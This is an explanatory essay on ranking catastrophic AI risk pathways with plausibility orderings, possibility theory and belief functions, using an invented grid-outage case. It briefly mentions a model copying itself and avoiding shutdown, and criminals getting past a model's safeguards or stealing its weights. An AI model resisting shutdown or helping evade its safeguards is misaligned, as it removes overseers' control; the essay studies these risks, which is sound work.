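# Ranking catastrophic AI pathways by plausibility instead of probability

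## Plausibility orderings and the risks they are used to rank

A plausibility ordering ranks events from more to less plausible and need not obey the laws of probability. For example, an analyst can judge that she would be more surprised by the theft of an AI model's files than by a break-in at a power company's network, and most surprised by a month-long blackout, without assigning a probability to any of them. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have developed several exact versions since the 1940s. The idea is attractive in AI safety because governments and AI developers want to know which routes to catastrophe deserve attention first, and many of those routes have no record of past cases or accepted theory from which to calculate a probability.

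### Threat models, pathways and safety cases

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, how they could cause it, and what obstacles they would face. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the version that Meta uses for its most advanced models, in which staff describe "threat scenarios" that cover the tasks a hostile actor would give the model, the capabilities the actor would exploit, and the other tools that might be involved. The evaluation finds this too coarse and suggests that Meta identify the individual steps of each route to harm, for instance with event trees, which trace what could follow from an event, or fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes.

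A pathway is a sequence of such steps, running from an AI system's existence or use to a catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws one for each of six risks. The pathway for cyberattacks starts with a model that has offensive skills, continues with someone misusing it to carry out an attack, and ends in consequences such as damage to critical infrastructure. Chin prefers "risk pathway modeling" to "threat modeling" because some pathways have no attacker, as when AI gradually displaces human workers until people can no longer pay for basic needs. The paper assigns no probabilities or severities, which is a defensible choice, but it makes all the pathways look equally plausible.

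The third basic concept is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a developer may argue, for example, that a model cannot cause a given harm, that it could but controls prevent it, or that people can trust it not to. Some doubt usually remains even when the evidence for most parts of the argument is strong.

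That doubt is hard to measure for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that aviation and nuclear engineers work with stable designs and known failure modes, whereas a model's behaviour varies with the prompt and its risks change when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. Feakins and colleagues also complain that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at release, while in older industries the case covers the system from design to decommissioning. An analyst who grades the remaining doubt would have to keep those grades up to date throughout that period.

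### Additivity, and doing without it

Probability is additive, meaning that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. A fair die shows a one with probability 1/6 and a two with probability 1/6, so it shows a one or a two with probability 1/3, and the probabilities of all six faces add up to 1. Because the total is fixed, someone who gives a blackout a probability of 2% must give its absence 98%, and someone who discovers a possibility missing from the list must lower the probabilities of others to make room for it.

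Probabilities must sum to one, which causes trouble with detailed stories about the future. Adam Kahane, a scenario planner at Shell, refused to attach probabilities to scenarios partly because so many variations are possible that any particular one has only an infinitesimal chance of being right. Ha-Duong (2006), in *Scenarios, probability and possible futures*, quotes the remark and replies that a future can be entirely possible without being in the least necessary. In an ordering without additivity, an event and its opposite can both be unsurprising. Someone who knows little about the grid may find it unsurprising if the lights stay on all year and equally unsurprising if they fail, without predicting either. Such a ranking carries less information than probabilities do, because nobody can work out from "more surprising" alone how many times less likely an event is, or how often to expect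 it in a hundred years.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what kind of uncertainty the analyst faces. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight separates randomness from ignorance with the example of two men about to draw a ball from an urn. One knows that it holds three red balls for every black one, so he understands how the draw is random and can give red a definite probability of 75%. The other knows only that the urn holds red and black balls. Knight concedes that if this man had to bet, he would have to treat the colours as equally likely. His 50% would look the same as the 50% of somebody who had counted equal numbers of each, but a look into the urn would change only the ignorant man's figure.

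An ordering lets the ignorant man report that green would surprise him but red or black would not. A defender of probability can answer that he should assign a second set of probabilities to the possible contents of the urn, which does record the difference between him and the person who counted them. He then needs a reason for those probabilities, and in this case he has none beyond symmetry.

Ha-Duong's list of kinds of ignorance includes both randomness and strategic uncertainty. Strategic uncertainty comes from the lies and disinformation of people who compete with one another. The uncertainty created by a criminal who looks for the weakest point in a network is more like this than like randomness.

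The dispute over probabilities of AI catastrophe closely resembles an earlier one in climate science. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, published emissions scenarios for the coming century and called them all "equally sound". They led to projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C. The earlier upper figure had been 3.5 °C, and little new science lay behind the increase. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that without probabilities, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. The scenarios' lead authors answered that no method of assigning probabilities a hundred years ahead was accepted widely enough to pass their review process. Other researchers produced probabilities anyway. One group's 90% range was 1.1 to 4.5 °C, and another's was 1.7 to 4.9 °C. Ha-Duong proposed degrees of possibility as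 a middle course, a way to mark the extreme futures as implausible without claiming to know their frequency.

### From Knight to Halpern

Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. If a champagne maker knows that a steady proportion of bottles will burst, customers pay for the loss like any other cost, and competition leaves no profit in bearing it. The same is true of fire once an insurer has grouped enough buildings together. Knight called uncertainty "risk" when people can measure it this way, by calculation or from statistics, and kept "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that nobody can form a group of similar cases. He conceded that the distinction makes no difference to conduct for a single decision considered in isolation.

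Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty but offered no substitute for probability. John Maynard Keynes came closer to offering one in the same year. Zappia (2022) recounts in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics* that Keynes held that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of them cannot even be ranked. The idea remained marginal. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they had a numerical probability for every event, including one-off events. Most economists took this to justify treating uncertainty as risk.

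By then, the British economist G. L. S. Shackle had taken a different approach. In *Expectation in Economics* (1949, second edition 1952), he treated expectation as an act of imagination in which a person pictures situations, dates them, and places each on a scale of belief. His measure was potential surprise, which he developed further in a 1961 book. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) explains how the measure works. A person asks how surprised she would be if an outcome occurred while she still saw the world as she does now. Zero means that little or nothing stands in the way, and the top of the scale, say 10, means complete astonishment. The question directs attention to obstacles, which suits pathway analysis because each step in a pathway has something that may block it.

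Grades of potential surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, because a person can firmly disbelieve any number of things at once. Derbyshire stresses this point in discussing what Shackle called the residual hypothesis, the category for everything nobody has thought of. A probability analysis has to give that category a share of the total probability, and no one knows how large the share should be. With potential surprise, an analyst can move a new scenario out of the residual category and onto the list without changing the grades already there. This reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it, because she still has to decide how surprising "something else" would be.

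The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, denies that Shackle was building on Knight, since Shackle's 1949 book mentions Knight in a single footnote and his 1961 book not at all. *Shackle and Modern Decision Theory* (Basili and Zappia, 2009) describes Shackle as the only critic of probability in decision theory with a formal alternative until the early 1970s. Shackle wanted to measure potential surprise on a scale with real units, but Spohn finds only a rudimentary procedure for doing so and concludes that potential surprise remained, in effect, an ordering.

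Later versions came mostly from outside economics. In 1978 Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer known for fuzzy logic, a way of computing with vague words such as "tall", proposed degrees of possibility. The computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed them into a full theory of possibility and its counterpart, necessity, in a 1988 book. Their possibility is the inverse of Shackle's surprise, so no surprise at all counts as full possibility. Spohn published ranking theory the same year. It grades disbelief, usually in whole numbers from zero up, and includes rules for changing the grades when evidence arrives. Spohn argues that Zadeh's approach confuses vagueness with lack of information. He has a rival theory to defend, but the criticism is fair, because doubt about whether Konstanz is a town or a city comes from the vagueness of the words, and no further information about Konstanz would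 remove it. In 2003 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern generalized all these theories with plausibility measures, which include ordinary probability as a special case but also allow values that are not numbers and pairs of values that cannot be compared.

### The example: a long power outage

We can compare these methods using an invented case. A criminal group wants to cut off a region's electricity, and an AI company runs a model that could help. The catastrophe, G, is a long outage. The group can cause it by two routes, which differ only in how they begin.

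| Step | What happens | Route | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The group gets usable help from the model | 1 | 1 |
| T | The group steals a copy of the model | 2 | 2 |
| B | The group enters the grid operator's network | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| C | The operator fails to contain the attack | 1 and 2 | 3 |

The numbers are made up and describe no real model, gang or grid. A grade of 0 would mean no surprise, and higher grades mean more surprise. For now, only the order of the grades matters. The distance from 1 to 3 has meaning only on some scales, and the methods differ in which kind of scale they use.

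Each later grade is conditional on the steps before it. The 1 for B means that a break-in would be mildly surprising once the group has the model's help or a stolen copy; for the same group without either, the grade might be much higher. Likewise, the 3 for C applies once the group has used the model to enter the operator's network. T is independent of A, so learning whether the group had obtained help from the company's own service would not change how surprising a theft would be.

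The two openings call for different defences. The company can make A harder by training the model to refuse such requests and by watching its customers' accounts, but neither measure affects a copy that thieves run on their own machines. To defend against T, the company has to guard the model's files. The operator's ability to contain an attack matters on both routes, and a failure to contain one already has the highest grade in the table.

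By the end, a reader should be able to judge how surprising G is on these grades, how much the answer depends on the method, and whether that answer would be more useful to a company or regulator than a rough probability.

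## Deciding whether a probability can be given

Before ranking the steps of a pathway, an analyst should check whether any of them can be given a probability, because a well-founded probability gives a company or regulator more information than a grade of surprise does. Researchers disagree about when a probability is well founded. Most of the dispute concerns whether AI will cause human extinction, but the arguments also apply to smaller events, where they sometimes lead to a different answer.

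### The case against extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act on any existing estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They don't object to companies or academics using such estimates. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people reasons that a sceptic could accept. In their view, a forecaster can supply such reasons only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or appeal to her own record of good judgement.

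Induction needs a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, forecasters have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who notes that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to the classes of failed negotiations and of countries leaving international agreements. Extinction by AI has no reference class as close as these, but a single step in an AI pathway may well have one.

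Deduction can work even for an event nobody has seen. No one has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this is much shakier and has no bearing on loss of control.

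A reader of the essay added another difference between asteroids and AI. With asteroids, we can ask how likely an impact is if nobody tries to prevent it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Anyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe therefore has to state which safeguards they assume.

A forecaster who has neither past cases nor a theory to rely on can still offer her record of good forecasts as a reason to trust her. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot show which group to believe, because ordinary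 scoring barely penalises people who overestimate rare risks.

In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, by at most one percentage point. On the logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, the first forecaster would need around a hundred million forecasts for a 95% chance of scoring better. On the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, she would need about a trillion. These numbers grow roughly as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, where ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster will give.

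These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about ordinary events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%, the logarithmic score would require roughly a thousand forecasts. A security company might collect that many about rare kinds of break-in. Nobody could collect that many about events like human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasts of extinction.

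Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, defends such exercises in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that decision-makers already rely on unstated forecasts and that it is better to state them. His example is that members of Congress who hold a hearing on AI risk are assuming that the risk is big enough to matter. But a person can judge that a risk is big enough to matter without believing any particular percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor have a related problem, because they expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. Another reader asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

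### The 250-fold disagreement

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, 250 times as high. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, ran it over eight weeks in 2023 with 22 participants. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to say more than 10%.

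The participants debated on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where the organisers asked each to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change someone's forecast for 2100. By the end, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments.

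The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the 250-fold gap doesn't show how far apart experts usually are. The medians in the earlier tournament differed by a factor of about eight. It is more telling that two well-informed groups still disagreed so much after weeks of discussion. Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for this.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which is moderate evidence that they had not misunderstood each other. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of their disagreement. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between them was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer would close only about 5% of that gap.

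Longer-term expectations mattered more. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median probabilities were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned participants thought of the many animal species that died out after humans arrived.

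Perhaps people dislike changing their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, only about 34% clearly reported that they or their opponent had shifted their beliefs. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence confirming their views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. This explanation fits AI more closely. In the 2022 tournament, people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

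Short-term forecasts can be checked against outcomes. In that tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. One question is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer the superforecasters' figures if we must use any.

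A policymaker can't solve the problem by averaging, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 25% is about 12.6%, while the geometric mean, another common way to pool estimates, is about 1.6%. Lohn adds that the two groups could agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and differ only on the evidence against it and on how much they don't know. Belief functions can record each of these separately. Participants in the study weren't asked about this, so nobody knows whether it is true of them.

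### Building a probability from a scenario

Rosenberg and colleagues' participants agreed about some parts of the future and disagreed about others, which suggests estimating the parts separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) do this for cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They choose a scenario with one type of attacker, target and method, then estimate how many groups will try it, how many attempts each will make in a year, how likely each stage is to succeed if the earlier stages have, and how much damage a successful attack will cause. For example, if twenty groups each make two attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and causing $10 million of damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year.

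The team first estimates these quantities without AI, using historical records where possible, and then asks experts how a model of a given ability would change them. A typical question names a coding task from a standard test and asks how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if that were the hardest task its model could do. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Experts can revise their answers after a group discussion. The answers are then turned into probability distributions for a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value from each distribution, calculates the damage for a year, and repeats the process many times. The team uses the resulting range of totals to estimate, for example, the chance that annual damage will exceed a billion dollars.

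The strongest argument for using numbers is that other people can find mistakes in them. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nothing happens, its builders know that something is wrong, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. When Murray and colleagues sent twelve probabilities to an expert reviewer, they falsified three of them, along with the reasons given, and he objected to all three. He was only one reviewer, but his response suggests that specialists know enough about cyberattacks to recognise a bad estimate, though a false probability of human extinction would be much harder to catch.

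The method also has serious weaknesses, many of which its own authors describe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on a workshop of 22 experts, describes them too. Murray and Lohn co-wrote it, so some of the criticism comes from people who build or study such models.

The workshop found problems with every source of data. Performance on a standard test can show that a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it. Incident records often leave out whether AI played a part. Experts can fill some of the gaps, but they need data to calibrate their judgement, and few know both AI and the field in question. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. They have experimented with using AI models in place of experts. Jackson and colleagues consider this promising but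 partly circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they are meant to measure.

Most risk models also treat uncertain quantities as independent. The number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten with five quantities to 45 with ten. Murray and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that their calculation ignores the possibility that more groups may attempt an attack if it is more likely to work. Suppose that attacks are either easy, with 30 attempts and a 10% success rate, or hard, with 10 attempts and a 2% success rate, and that both cases are equally likely. The expected number of successes is then 1.6, but multiplying the average number of attempts (20) by the average success rate (6%) gives 1.2.

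The models also leave out many scenarios. Murray and colleagues assign no probability to routes they haven't modelled, and expect their method to underestimate the total where a few extreme events cause most of the damage. Workshop participants thought that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on risk. This is a problem for a regulator who wants to know whether a system is safe enough, but matters less to a company deciding which defence to improve first.

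Models of the worst events are the hardest to validate. Engineers can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, and the purpose of the models is to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing single parts of a model, for instance by comparing its estimate with an experiment in which novice hackers attempt a task with an AI's help. They also recommend building several models and comparing the results. They count it as a good sign if two models disagree widely about annual damage but agree that one safeguard is better than another. So even people who build probabilistic models sometimes care more about the ranking than the amounts. Still, two models that share a mistaken assumption can agree on the wrong ranking.

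*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks for less precision. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers combine the failure rates of a system's parts, such as the generators, lines and transformers of a power network. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these, and an AI model may fail in a way nobody anticipated. The paper therefore has assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each of which may span a factor of ten.

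Giving a probability band is more honest than giving an exact figure, but an assessor still needs a reason to choose one band over the next. Bands also widen quickly when steps are combined. If three successive steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of all three is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

### A test for each step

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are convincing for extinction as a whole, while Murray and colleagues' method is most convincing for common types of cyberattack. An analyst should therefore decide separately for each step in a pathway whether a probability can be given, by asking three questions.

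1. Is there a reference class, with enough past cases that came about in a similar way?
2. Is there a causal model that people have tested well enough to derive a number from it?
3. Is there a calibrated expert? Events to which she gives a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time, and her record should cover similar questions with similarly low probabilities. A hundred forecasts of 1% aren't enough, because the single event we would expect could easily have followed from a true rate of 0.5% or 2%.

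The analyst can give a probability or a range if the answer to at least one of these questions is clearly yes. If every answer is no, she should rank the pathways by plausibility instead. She could still use Savage's theorem to derive a probability from her own bets, but the theorem gives nobody else a reason to accept that probability. This limitation matters more to a regulator, who must justify a decision to the public, than to a company making private plans.

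Suppose that the analyst finds the following evidence for the outage.

| Step | Reference class | Causal model | Calibrated expert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the group gets help from the model | Only trials by the company's own testers | No | No | Ordering |
| T: the group steals a copy | No | No | No | Ordering |
| B: the group enters the operator's network | Many recorded break-ins | No | Yes, for ordinary break-ins | Probability |
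| C: the operator fails to contain the attack | No | Only for the equipment | No | Ordering |

Step B passes because, as Lohn notes, cyber intrusions are common enough for people to collect statistics about them. The analyst should still give a range, because she has to adjust the rate for the AI model's help, which the older records don't reflect. Step A is borderline. The company can count how often its testers get past the safeguards, but criminals may be more persistent or inventive, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model is safe. For step C, engineers may be able to calculate how long repairs would take after a given amount of damage, but not how well the operator's staff would respond to an attacker who keeps changing tactics.

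Both routes therefore include steps that have only a grade, and the analyst can't multiply those grades by B's probability. She can keep B's grade of 1 for the ranking and record its probability beside it. If B has a 20% chance of success once the group has the model's help or a stolen copy, the group's chance of causing a long outage by these routes can't be higher than 20%, even if the probabilities of A, T and C are unknown.

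If she refused to give the number, she would lose that ceiling. She also couldn't check the estimate against next year's break-ins or compare the cost of a defence with the number of break-ins it would prevent. A grade of 1 for each attempt wouldn't let the operator work out the combined risk of repeated attempts either. With a 20% chance each time, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one break-in.

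## Grading events by possibility and necessity

For steps A, T and C of the outage, the analyst has grades of surprise but no probabilities. Possibility theory gives her simple rules for working out the grade of any event from the grades of the outcomes that make it up. It reverses Shackle's scale, so an outcome that wouldn't surprise her at all has possibility 1 and an outcome she rules out has possibility 0.

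### The axioms

Start with a finite list of states, exactly one of which is true. An event is any set of these states. Dubois and Prade, in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications*, give every event a degree of possibility, written Π, which obeys three axioms:

1. The set of all the states has possibility 1.
2. The empty set has possibility 0.
3. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two possibilities: Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)).

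Under the third axiom, an event is as possible as its most possible state, so the analyst only has to grade the states. Probability also obeys the first two axioms, but when A and B can't both happen, the probability of A or B is the sum of their probabilities rather than the maximum.

Suppose the criminal group is already inside the grid operator's network. The operator may stop the attack before the power fails, stop it after a short outage, or fail to contain it, which leads to a long outage. The third outcome is step C, which has a surprise of 3. The analyst assigns a surprise of 0 to the first outcome and 1 to the second. She can then convert her grades to a five-level possibility scale, on which surprises of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become possibilities of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and a possibility of 0 means impossible. The levels are evenly spaced only for convenience.

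She also needs a way to express confidence, because a possibility of 1 means only that nothing stands in the way of an event. For this she uses necessity, which is one minus the possibility of the negation:

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

An event is necessary to the degree that its opposite is impossible. The three states give these results:

| Event | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| No outage | 1 | 0.25 |
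| Short outage | 0.75 | 0 |
| Long outage | 0.25 | 0 |
| Short or long outage | 0.75 | 0 |
| No outage or a short one | 1 | 0.75 |

Every event in the table with any necessity has a possibility of 1, as the axioms require. "A or not A" covers all the states, so its possibility is 1. By the third axiom, that 1 is the larger of Π(A) and Π(not A), so at least one of them must be 1. If A has some necessity, then Π(not A) is below 1 by definition, so Π(A) must be 1. An analyst therefore can't be even slightly certain of a claim that she considers less than fully possible.

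The necessity of "A and B" is the smaller of the necessities of A and B, because the claim is false if either part is false. There is no such rule for "or". The analyst gives "no outage" a necessity of 0.25 and "short outage" a necessity of 0, but she gives 0.75 to the claim that one or the other will happen. She is fairly sure that there won't be a long outage, but much less sure that there won't be one at all. Dubois and Prade count this as an advantage in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic* (2025), since people are often certain of a general claim without being certain of any specific version of it.

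The first axiom requires at least one state to be fully possible, but an analyst may find every state on her list somewhat surprising. This means she has either forgotten a state or relied on conflicting sources. She could raise all the grades until the highest reaches 1, but *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024) warns that the more she has to raise them, the less physical meaning they have. For a list of ways an AI system might cause a disaster, it would be better to look for a missing state first.

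### Full ignorance

An analyst who knows nothing about what would follow the break-in gives all three states a possibility of 1. A long outage and its absence are then both fully possible, and each has a necessity of 0. An analyst who instead gave each a probability of one half would expect long outages after about half of such break-ins, whereas the ignorant analyst has no expectation about how often they happen.

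The probabilities also depend on how she divides up the states. If she gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3, the probability of some outage is 2/3. If she had treated short and long outages as one state, it would have been 1/2, even though she knew nothing more about the grid. "Some outage" has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0 with either division.

Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001) point out in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory* that when a person bets on every state at equal rates, her rates don't show whether she knows that a random process makes the states equally likely or knows nothing about them. The same is true in Knight's example of the urn.

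Dubois and Prade recommend the principle of minimal specificity, which is to start from ignorance and lower a state's possibility only when there is a reason to. If the analyst knew only that a long outage was impossible to degree 0.75, she would lower its possibility to 0.25 and leave a short outage at 1. She therefore needs a separate reason for the table's 0.75 for a short outage.

Treating a threat that nobody has studied as fully possible is a cautious default for safety work, but it also leaves an analyst who has little evidence with almost everything tied at the top of the ranking. *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* (Dubois and Prade, 2015) uses the opposite default for statistical data. It assumes that whatever nobody has observed is impossible, which would be a poor assumption for catastrophes without precedent.

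### An order, or a limit on probability

So far only the order of the degrees has mattered. On this qualitative reading, the analyst could replace 0.75 and 0.25 with 0.9 and 0.01, or with "slightly surprising" and "very surprising". "One minus" then means reversing the order of the scale. To compare two events, she compares the most plausible state in each.

The philosopher David Lewis used an ordering of this kind in a 1973 book about sentences such as "If I were rich, I would buy a big boat". He ranked possible worlds by their similarity to the actual one. Roughly, the sentence is true if the speaker buys a boat in the most similar worlds in which he is rich. Lewis called the ordering comparative possibility. Its main rule is that if A is at least as possible as B, then "A or C" is at least as possible as "B or C", whatever C is. Dubois later independently found the same rule while looking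 for a counterpart to rankings of events by probability.

Dubois also proved in 1986 that possibility measures are the only functions with values between 0 and 1 that match such an ordering exactly. *An Ordinal View of Independence with Application to Plausible Reasoning* (2013) restates this result. An analyst who ranks all events by Lewis's rule therefore accepts the maximum in the third axiom, even if she assigns no numbers.

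Under Lewis's rule, two events that differ in possibility can become equally possible when the same outcome is added to both. A short outage is more possible than a long one, but "short outage or no outage" and "long outage or no outage" both have possibility 1. If these were probabilities, the first would still be higher. The rule also makes "short or long outage" in the table no more possible than "short outage", although it covers more ways for the power to fail.

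On the quantitative reading, the distances between the numbers matter too. The possibility of an event is an upper limit on its probability, and its necessity is a lower limit:

N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A)

The table would then mean that the probability of a long outage after a break-in is at most 25%, and that the probability of no outage is at least 25%. Many sets of probabilities fit these limits, such as 50% for no outage, 40% for a short one and 10% for a long one. Probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% don't fit, because the probability of no outage is below 25%.

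The analyst has no basis for this second reading, because she chose the spacing of her scale for convenience and knows nothing about the operator that supports a ceiling of 25%. If she published the table without saying which reading she meant, a regulator could easily mistake the degrees for limits on probability.

Even with good evidence, an event can have an informative lower limit or an informative upper limit, but not both, because any event with a necessity above 0 has a possibility of 1. If the analyst puts the probability of step B, the break-in, between 15% and 25%, she can give B a possibility of 0.25, but its necessity must then be 0, so she loses the 15% lower limit. A probability interval would keep both limits. Dubois and Prade acknowledge the related weakness that a possibility measure allows many sets of probabilities, "arguably too many".

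### Evidence that points one way

Glenn Shafer developed Dempster-Shafer theory in 1976 from Arthur Dempster's work. The theory shows what kind of evidence a possibility measure suits. An analyst divides a total weight of 1 among sets of states. The weight on a set represents evidence that the true state is in that set, without indicating which state it is. Her belief in an event is the total weight on sets that lie entirely inside it. The event's Plausibility, with a capital P, is the total weight on sets that overlap with it.

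Suppose she uses her evidence to put a weight of 0.25 on "no outage" and 0.5 on "no outage or a short one". She puts the remaining 0.25 on all three states together because she can't be more specific. Only the last set includes a long outage, so the Plausibility of a long outage is 0.25. A short outage has a Plausibility of 0.75, and no outage has a Plausibility of 1. These values equal the possibilities in the table, and her beliefs equal the necessities.

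The numbers match because each of her three sets contains the one before it. For any two events A and B, one therefore overlaps with every set that the other overlaps with. "A or B" overlaps with no additional sets, so its Plausibility is the larger of the two, as the third axiom requires. Spohn quotes Shafer's description of this kind of evidence as "pointing in a single direction".

Evidence often conflicts. Suppose a practice drill suggests the operator would stop the attack in time, an inspection of its backup systems suggests it would fail to contain the attack, and the analyst gives each finding a weight of 0.5. No outage and a long outage then each have a Plausibility of 0.5, but "one or the other" has a Plausibility of 1. A possibility measure would assign it the larger of the two values, 0.5, so the analyst can't turn these Plausibilities into a possibility measure without hiding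 the conflict.

Such conflicts are likely with AI models. A company's own testers may fail to get dangerous help from a model while outside researchers succeed. Lohn's idea of recording the evidence for and against catastrophe separately also needs more than a possibility measure. A possibility measure cannot represent evidence on both sides, because any claim with some necessity must be fully possible. An analyst facing such a dispute should use belief functions instead.

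### Events that cannot be compared

Possibility measures also require her to rank every pair of events or declare a tie. Halpern (2014), in *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks*, drops this requirement. His plausibility measures give each event a value from a set in which some pairs may have no order between them, and they have to meet only three conditions:

1. The empty set has the lowest value.
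2. The set of all states has the highest value.
3. If one event contains another, the wider event is at least as plausible as the narrower one.

Probability, possibility and belief functions all meet these conditions. So do Shafer's plausibility functions, but Friedman and Halpern (2013) warn in *Plausibility Measures* that their own measures have no other connection to Shafer's functions. They explain the shared name by saying there are "simply not that many words" for kinds of uncertainty.

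The third condition fits uncertainty but not everything else people might grade. Friedman and Halpern give the example of grading information by how happy someone would be to have it. She may prefer knowing that the truth is one particular state to knowing only that it is one of two, so the wider event would have the lower value. An analyst who confuses how plausible an outcome is with how welcome it would be can break the condition in this way.

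Halpern shows how incomparable events arise when an analyst has several candidate probabilities. One method is to keep only the lowest and highest probability of each event, and to rank one event above another only if its whole range lies above the other's. This can lose information. Suppose one expert gives theft of the model, T, a probability of 5% and help from the model, A, 10%, while another gives them 20% and 30%. The range for T, 5% to 20%, overlaps the range for A, 10% to 30%, so this method leaves the events unranked, although both experts consider A more likely.

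Halpern instead ranks A at least as high as T if A is at least as likely as T under every candidate probability. This holds for both experts, so A comes first. If a third expert gave T 15% and A 10%, the two events would be incomparable. The method also works with orderings instead of probabilities, so the experts don't need to give numbers.

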